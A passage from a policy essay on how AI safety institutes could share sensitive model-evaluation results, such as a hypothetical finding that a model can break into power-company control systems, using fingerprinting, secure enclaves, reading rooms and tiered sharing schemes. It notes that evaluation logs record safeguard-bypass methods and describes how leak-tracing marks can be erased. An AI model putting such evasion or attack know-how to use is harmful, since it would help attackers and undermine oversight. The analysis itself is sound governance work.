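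Tardos's code needs 100*c*² ln(*n*/*ε*) marks. Here *c* is the largest number of colluders it must withstand, *n* is the number of recipients and *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of accusing an innocent one. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, improved the scoring and the proof, and cut the 100 to 23.79. For ten recipients, two colluders and a 1% chance of a false accusation, their code needs:

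23.79 × 2² × ln(10/0.01) ≈ 657 marks

Tardos's original version needs a length of about 2,763, and the shorter code needs about 4,108 to withstand five colluders. The proofs guarantee that these lengths are enough, so even shorter lengths might work in practice.

### Short reports and long logs

A ten-page report might have 5,000 words. If an editor can safely vary one word in fifty, it has room for 100 marks. That is plenty for ten partners who never compare copies, but AISI needs 657 if two of them do. A log of 100,000 lines with a mark every hundred lines has room for 1,000. Film companies face a similar limit. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues say a typical system can reliably recover about seven marks per minute of video, so 657 marks would take up a 94-minute film.

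Even if a report has room for enough marks, the recipients may remove them. The proofs assume that colluders change nothing in the places where their copies agree. According to a formula in *The Blob* (2020), the code must be four times as long if they can also erase half of the marks they cannot see. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that a mark that depends on exact wording no longer matches once the wording changes. Rewriting the whole report, which a language model can do in seconds, may therefore erase nearly all of the marks.

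Retyping a document can be enough to prevent a leaked copy from being traced. In May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of secret drafts from trade talks between the US and the EU. The copies it received had features that could identify them, so Greenpeace retyped the documents and removed those features before publishing.

AISI could hide marks in a log file's timestamps, but a single recipient could remove them by rounding every time to the nearest minute. Colluders could also keep the entries that match across their copies and replace the others with values that none of them had received, an attack that *NCorr-FP* (2025) describes. The commands are the most dangerous part of the log, because a thief needs only them to repeat an attack, and they are also the hardest to mark, because AISI can hardly vary them without breaking them.

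Marking the facts would work better, such as by leaving a different minor finding out of each copy, because that difference could survive rewriting. But AISI's partners would be working from different evidence, and a partner that found out might reasonably wonder what else AISI had left out. Changing a number would be worse, because someone might rely on the false figure.

### Showing a result without sending it

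A sender can avoid giving out copies by inviting partners to a supervised reading room, perhaps in its embassy. Readers leave their phones outside, and the sender may check their notes. From February 2016, for example, members of the German parliament could read drafts from the same US–EU trade talks in a guarded room at the economics ministry, but could not copy them out.

This would suit the full logs of the Zero Energy test quite well. An American specialist could spend a day checking how AISI scored the 23 successful runs, and would remember the general techniques afterwards but very few of the exact commands. It would suit an urgent warning badly, because a power company would need the details on hand to protect itself. Specialists also need their usual software to analyse a large log, so the sender would have to provide it.

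With remote queries, the partner submits a question and the sender returns only the answer. AISI could keep the logs on its own server and give CAISI a mock version with the same layout but invented contents. CAISI's analysts would use the mock version to write a program, and AISI would check the program and run it on the real logs. CAISI might then learn that 9 of the 23 successful runs used a stolen password.

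The sender has to watch for combinations of questions that reveal individual results. If CAISI knew that 9 runs had used a stolen password, then asked about every run except the seventh and the answer was 8, it would know that the seventh run had used one. With enough such questions, it could reconstruct much of the log. AISI could refuse narrow questions or limit their number, but then the partner would learn less. A question about one type of control system also suggests to AISI that the partner is worried about that system.

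### Running a partner's test in secure hardware

Secure hardware can let a partner run its own test on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Current arrangements for outside tests protect the tester's secrets poorly, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

The hardware, called a secure enclave, encrypts everything in the computer's memory so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. The developer and the tester both check that hash before they upload the model and the test questions. Each must approve the other's code. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen and shuts down.

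AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried this in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a very small experiment in which GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing the test and agreeing to it.

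Google DeepMind announced the first two tests with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models. In one, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

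Both tests ran successfully. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The pilots show that a government institute can test a company's private model without revealing the questions to the company. Trask, Messing and colleagues' technical paper, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), gives no scores for the model, so the pilots do not show whether the method gives the same results as an ordinary test.

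The protection was also incomplete. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what the enclave was running. The testers also could not inspect all of the code, because rewriting Google's private components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it, but a government testing a foreign company's model might not.

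Enclave software can also have ordinary flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in a system Meta had built to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Eight were serious and could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

The pilots used one graphics processor, but the largest models need many. Cyber tests would be harder still. An enclave has to block most outgoing traffic, so a test like Zero Energy would need its whole simulated network inside the protected system, and runs can last more than a day. Trask and colleagues mention cyber tests only as a future possibility.

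Even a perfect enclave would not stop onward transfer of the results. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses, and could have passed them on. If the two sides agreed to release only a score, the tester would have less to leak but could not check the transcripts for the kind of scoring error that the Network's first joint exercise uncovered.

### What a reader remembers

None of these measures can stop an official from repeating what they have read. Suppose an official reads, on a locked screen in a guarded room, that a certain control system still accepts its factory password. They could tell someone over dinner in one sentence, and the disclosure could not be undone. The sender can only try to get the password changed before the wrong person hears about it.

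Long technical material is much harder to pass on from memory. Hardly anyone could recite a 15-hour attack log, so controlling the file protects most of its value. But AISI's most urgent secret may be an unfixed flaw that fits in one sentence, which a reader could easily remember and repeat.

Boneh and Shaw argue that marking copies deters leaks because people expect the sender to trace them, and access logs should have a similar effect. I think this is true of officials who might give a document to a journalist, because the document becomes public, the sender can examine it, and the official could lose their career.

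The argument is weaker for a government that quietly gives a result to one of its own companies. In the earlier example, a partner gained 10 from a breach and stood to lose 100 if the sender found out, so the chance of discovery had to exceed 10% to deter it. To trace a leak through marks, the sender must first obtain the leaked copy. If the sender finds only 5% of leaked copies and can trace 90% of those, the chance of discovery is 4.5%, which is too low to deter the breach.

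A trace can also point to the wrong government. If each investigation had a 1% chance of a false accusation, a sender that investigated 50 leaks could have about a 40% chance of wrongly accusing someone at least once. AISI could reduce the 1% to 0.01% fairly easily, by using about 1,096 marks instead of 657. Even a correct trace identifies only the copy that leaked. If hackers stole Japan's copy, Japan would appear to have broken its promise. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), which is about marking images, recommends combining such evidence with access logs and human review, and never treating it as sufficient proof of wrongdoing.

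## How could a government decide what to send to an uncertain partner?

A government has the most control over a result before anyone else has read it. It also has options between sending the full report and sending nothing, and several researchers and testing institutes have suggested how to decide what to share and what to withhold.

### Two questions and three tiers

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, offers a scheme for this decision. It starts by asking whether sharing would do any good, for example by building trust, helping other institutes do better work or bringing their views closer together. If it would, the sender asks two questions:

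1. Does the information include anything sensitive or proprietary?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into more capable models or increase risks to national security?

The answer to each question can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, the sender should share by default. If either answer is yes, the information stays out of the Network for now, though the sender might still give it to a trusted ally. Otherwise, the sender decides case by case, according to its own country's priorities.

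| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons from running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share with the whole Network |
| "Gray Area" | Preliminary research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results of tests run after release, results of pre-release tests once the model is out | Decide case by case |
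| "High Trust" | Results of pre-release tests before the model is out, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the Network, perhaps share with an ally |

The same result can therefore change tier on the day a model is released. Before release, a leak could reveal the upcoming model to the developer's competitors and damage the developer's relationship with the institute. These risks are smaller after release, although Thurnherr expects developers may still object to detailed results. AISI's score for GPT-6.2 Astra would have moved down a tier in mid-November 2026, within days of the end of testing.

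A model's release does much less to reduce the sensitivity of a report's other contents. The attack techniques in the Zero Energy logs are as useful to a thief after launch as before. A weakness in safeguards becomes more dangerous at launch, because hardly anyone can access the model before then. For this material, the date of the fix matters more than the date of release.

Thurnherr's sorting doesn't always follow from her questions. She writes that leaked test methods could help malicious actors bring out a model's dangerous abilities, which seems to be a yes to the second question, yet she puts detailed methods in the gray area. This is probably because the category is too broad, covering both harmless methods for finding biased answers and potentially harmful ones for finding software flaws. Thurnherr acknowledges this and says that narrower categories would leave fewer "unclear" answers.

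She also expects the scheme to need frequent revision, because the Network's membership could change, the UK and the US could lose their head start, or their institutes could gain legal powers over developers. The scheme leaves out the staff time that sharing takes, the difficulty of changing a plan others have adopted, and the risk of a research "monoculture", in which institutes copy one another's methods and so repeat one another's mistakes.

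Both questions leave a bigger gap when the partner is uncertain, because they are about the information and not who will receive it. A sender still has to judge for itself whether this government would honor a caveat.

### Advice on what evaluators should disclose

Canada's AI Safety Institute favours openness, with exceptions for dangerous material. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), it advises evaluators to explain, at a minimum, the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the findings, and any conflict of interest.

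The advice is most useful on what to send in place of withheld material. If the questions in a biology test are too dangerous to share, the evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked them, and perhaps add invented examples. A partner could then judge whether the test was sound without receiving the real questions.

A partner that gets only a score also needs to know how uncertain that score is. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that reproduces ISED's range, gives a success rate between about 76% and 100%.

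ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments, and the developers. It says evaluators could securely send jailbreak methods to trustworthy parties with an established role in safety, such as the Network's members. Under Thurnherr's second question, a sender would probably not share a working jailbreak with the Network as a whole. Her approach is safer when a partner is uncertain, because a sender can infer very little about a member's computer security from its membership.

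The 2026 *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers how to run automated tests. It recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, along with the exact settings and any methods used to bypass safeguards. A partner would need much of this information to check a result, but it would also be useful to someone who stole it. The document has no section on who may receive the logs. It also excludes tests of safeguards and most of the special problems of testing agents, though the AI Security Institute says the Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

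It recommends that evaluators tag each log with the run's purpose, settings and relation to other runs. This could help with partial sharing, because AISI could send a partner the tags without the logs. The tags would show, for example, that a reported score came from the final test rather than an earlier trial.

### What even rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of working on AI safety with a rival, which is a harder case than an uncertain friend. The work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about something else (such as the defences of a power grid), or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in shared software. Thurnherr co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on her scheme.

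On these grounds, Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems, and verification mostly confirms what a government or company has already claimed. Common protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident, mostly contain what everyone already knows.

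Evaluations are riskier to share partly because of elicitation methods. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Some developers have since built this method into their products.

The division is not strict. Rivals could probably compare tests for false or biased answers without revealing secrets, and they could use the same testing software. Verification also carries risks, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may learn how its security works.

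Bucknall and colleagues cite two Cold War ideas that suit a cautious sender. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Governments could similarly agree in advance on how much detail a report about an AI incident should contain.

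### Between everything and nothing

AISI would have at least five options for its hypothetical finding that a model can break into power companies' control systems:

1. A bare warning. AISI names the type of equipment and tells the partner to disconnect it from the internet until the maker has a fix. This gives an attacker little help, but the partner may not be able to act on it, or may not believe it.

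2. A summary without methods. This adds which model AISI tested, how often it succeeded, under what conditions and with what uncertainty. The partner can judge how serious the problem is but cannot reproduce the attack.

3. A delayed release. AISI holds the full report until power companies have installed the fix. This works well for a scientific comparison and badly for a partner that is already under attack.

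4. A test that the partner runs itself. The partner gets access to the model from the developer, perhaps through secure hardware, and finds out for itself. AISI reveals almost nothing, but the partner needs skilled staff and the developer's consent, and AISI has no say over where the partner's own results go.

5. A smaller circle. AISI sends the full report only to the few governments that need it and can protect it.

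Adan and colleagues would build the smaller circle into the Network itself. Core members would need strong cybersecurity and would have access to all shared resources. Associate members would have access to only some, which would suit a country with weaker security or one that core members hesitate to work with closely. Companies and other outsiders could join particular projects as observers. The drawback is that a government may resent its tier.

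In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson study governments that have evidence of another country breaking international rules. They explain why removing the secret parts of a document often fails. The removed parts may be exactly what a court or an inspector needs, and readers who know that the sender has a stake in the outcome may suspect that it is manipulating them. Sharing with only a few trusted governments doesn't always help either, because they may not be the ones the sender has to persuade.

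These objections are weaker for a software flaw, since a power company can check its own equipment and doesn't have to prove anyone's guilt. They are much stronger if the US tells other governments that a Chinese model is dangerous. American developers would gain from that conclusion, so a summary without evidence would convince few skeptics.

### An illustrative choice

Suppose AISI has prepared three versions of the power-system finding. It scores the benefit of sending each one, and the loss if it leaks, in the same invented units. A version is worth sending if:

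*B* > *p* × *L*

Here *B* is the benefit, *p* is the chance of a leak and *L* is the loss if one happens. If more than one version passes, AISI should choose the one with the largest *B* − *p* × *L*. The leak chances, 32.7% for ten partners and 11.2% for three, come from the earlier illustration in which partners sometimes pass a result on.

| Version | Benefit | Loss if it leaks | Net value, ten partners | Net value, three partners |
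|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 12 | 40 | −1.1 | 7.5 |
| Summary | 7 | 10 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Warning | 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

With ten partners, the summary is the best choice, and the full report isn't worth sending because its expected loss of 13.1 is larger than its benefit. With three partners, the full report is best. It beats the summary whenever the chance of a leak is below 16.7%, which at these rates means four partners or fewer. The warning is best only when the chance of a leak is above 44.4%, which means fifteen partners or more.

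The table assumes that each benefit stays the same however many governments receive the report, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. Ten countries can protect more power stations than three. Suppose that the benefits in the table are for three partners and grow in proportion to the number of partners. For ten partners, the full report would then have a benefit of 40 and a net value of 26.9, compared with 20.1 for the summary, so AISI should send all ten the full report. The choice depends on how much each extra partner could do with the extra detail, because a country that doesn't use the equipment adds to the risk of a leak and gains almost nothing.

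AISI could also send different versions to different partners. If three get the full report and seven get the summary, the expected loss is at most 6.9, about half of what it would be if all ten got the full report.

Waiting can also change the answer. Suppose power companies install a fix within six weeks, after which the full report would do 9 units of good and, if it leaked, only 8 units of harm. Sending it to ten partners would then have a net value of 6.4, which is better than sending the summary today. AISI could send the warning in the meantime.

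The example gives all three versions the same chance of leaking, though a one-sentence warning is much easier to repeat than a long log. It also treats a small chance of a disaster the same as a large chance of a nuisance if the average harm is the same. A government holding a result about biological weapons might reasonably refuse to send it even if the expected benefit exceeded the expected harm. Nobody has real figures for any of these quantities. The calculation is useful mainly because officials have to say which partner would use which detail, and for what.

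### How nuclear and chemical inspectors keep secrets

A government can also give a secret to an international body that promises to act on it without sharing it further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they are complying with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Inspectors from both see designs and business records that a company would not want its competitors to have.

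The safeguards rules reprinted in IAEA (2026) require the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Its staff may share them only with the director general and with colleagues the director general has authorised to know them. American companies can also ask their own government for special handling of sensitive information. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, then weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

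The OPCW's rules, in OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, are more detailed, and several would suit AI results:

- The country that supplies information about itself can designate it as confidential, and the OPCW can release any information with that country's express consent.
- Inspectors ask only for what they need, and make no record of unrelated things they happen to see.
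- Some plans and photographs stay under lock and key at the factory.
- The OPCW turns an inspection report into a less sensitive form, if necessary, before sending it to other countries.
- A country gets at least 30 days' notice before a new employee gains access to its secrets.
- Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.
- A government that receives information from the OPCW must explain, on request, how it handles it.

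If an OPCW employee leaks confidential information, the director general must investigate promptly and punish the employee, and in serious cases can waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a government and the OPCW. But the OPCW isn't liable for what its staff leak, so a company that loses a trade secret this way can't claim compensation from it.

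These bodies do not satisfy everyone. In a letter on the IAEA's website, Iran complained that leaks of confidential information, or unauthorised access to it, had been a critical problem for two decades. This is an allegation, and Iran had an interest in discrediting the IAEA, which was investigating it. But the letter does show that a country can use a suspected leak as a reason to cooperate less.

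Some evidence suggests that better protection leads governments to share more. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) compiled data on intelligence disclosures and studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The finding about sharing is more relevant here and easier to believe, because many things affect whether a country builds a secret facility, and the IAEA was also strengthening its inspections. According to a document published by the Acronym Institute, the agency updated its secrecy rules as it introduced more sensitive inspection measures.

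Carnegie and Carson also interviewed people who work with such organisations. They concluded that sensitive information rarely leaked from the bodies they studied, partly because staffs were small and few people could read it. One interviewee admitted that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. They continued to use it because it still kept their secrets from everyone else.

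In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) argues that sharing intelligence with international inspectors is risky for both sides but critical to checking compliance with arms control agreements. Spy agencies are better at finding the first hint of cheating, while inspectors can visit a site openly and their findings have more legitimacy.

### What an AI version would need

Carnegie and Carson argue that a body of this kind needs secure storage and a reputation for unbiased technical judgement. For AI, its staff would need to read a 15-hour attack log and decide whether the finding is right. Ideally they would rerun the test, so developers would have to trust the body with their models. Adan and colleagues suggest that a more formal Network could include a clearing house for information, which they compare to the secure exchanges between national units that investigate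 financial crime.

The founding governments would have to decide who can consent to a release. The OPCW asks the country that the information is about. But AISI is British, and its power-system finding is about an American model and, say, Japanese power stations. The developer might want the finding kept secret, while the power companies might want every detail. Giving all of them a veto would probably prevent anything from being released in time.

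The notice period would also have to be much shorter. If a body had given 30 days' notice of a new specialist, as the OPCW does, on the day AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI would have published the Zero Energy results before the specialist could open the file.

Keeping a single copy of the results with a joint body reduces the number of partners who can leak them, but a successful attack on that body's system would expose every member's results at once.

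The comparison with the IAEA and the OPCW is weakest on legal powers. Countries accept inspections because they have signed treaties, whereas most AI developers voluntarily let institutes test their models. Carnegie and Carson see a problem with governments choosing which secrets to give the older bodies, and an AI body would also have this problem. The US could share its findings on Chinese models and withhold those on American ones, and everything it shared might still be true.

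### The case for sharing more

Withholding a warning can also cause harm. If AISI says nothing about the power-system flaw and criminals find it independently, the partner's hospitals may lose electricity because of a risk the UK government knew about. Nobody will attribute that harm to secrecy, since the partner may never learn that AISI could have warned it. A bare warning has so little downside that a sender should need a good reason to withhold one. This holds only if the warning contains enough to act on, which "Be careful with your control systems" does not.

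A finding that only one government has seen may also be wrong, and a partner who reads only a summary would not catch the kind of scoring error found in the Network's first joint exercise. A cautious sender could ask the partner to run a separate test. If the partner has no access to the model, the sender could let the partner's specialist read the logs under supervision. Thurnherr's worry about a monoculture favors the separate test, because a partner that copies AISI's method may also copy its errors.

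Exclusion can also cause distrust. Thurnherr thinks openness by the UK and the US could show that they take their responsibilities seriously and make later cooperation easier. If institutes don't agree on standards, developers might move to countries with weaker ones. A sender can reduce distrust by publishing the security conditions a government must meet to receive more. This would do little for a country that the sender excludes because it is a rival, and giving that reason would be more honest than citing weak security.

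The hardest objection to answer is that secrecy shields developers. An institute that depends on a company for access to its next model has a motive to call an embarrassing result "sensitive". ISED's advice to disclose conflicts of interest helps a little, since readers can see this dependence. Officials could also record whether they are withholding a result because it would help an attacker or because it would upset the developer, and set a date to review the decision. If the only reason is commercial, the restriction should usually end when the model comes out.

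Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute in which South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs to the EU, saying that this would hurt them commercially. The EU couldn't tell whether that was true or whether South Korea was withholding the figures because they would have proved the EU's case. An independent reader with access to the figures could have told the EU which explanation was right, without publishing them.

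### What developers could do

Developers can respond to all this by no longer taking part. Thurnherr warns that a company may give AISI less information if AISI shares it too widely, and that AISI may not even know what to ask for. Work on common standards would probably suffer as well. The UK would then have gained a partner's goodwill but lost the access to developers' information that made it worth listening to.

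This can change the values in the illustration. Suppose access to the developer's next model is worth 50 units to AISI, and sending three partners the full report without consent adds a 5% chance of losing that access. The expected loss is 2.5, so the net value of sending the full report falls from 7.5 to 5.0. If the developer doesn't mind AISI sending the summary, which is worth 5.9, AISI should send the summary instead.

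The threat is plausible, but it is mostly a prediction by outside researchers. When AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, the reported reason was American policy, and nobody accused AISI of leaking. A company that stopped working with AISI over one careless email would also lose its help in finding weaknesses, and would have to explain the decision to customers.

AISI could settle much of this before a test begins. Its agreement with a developer could let it send an urgent warning to any affected government without asking the developer first, and send a summary to named partners once the model is released. The full report would still need the developer's consent each time. If a developer refused to allow even the warning, AISI couldn't tell a foreign government that a power company there was exposed, so AISI should find out about any such refusal before it accepts the model.
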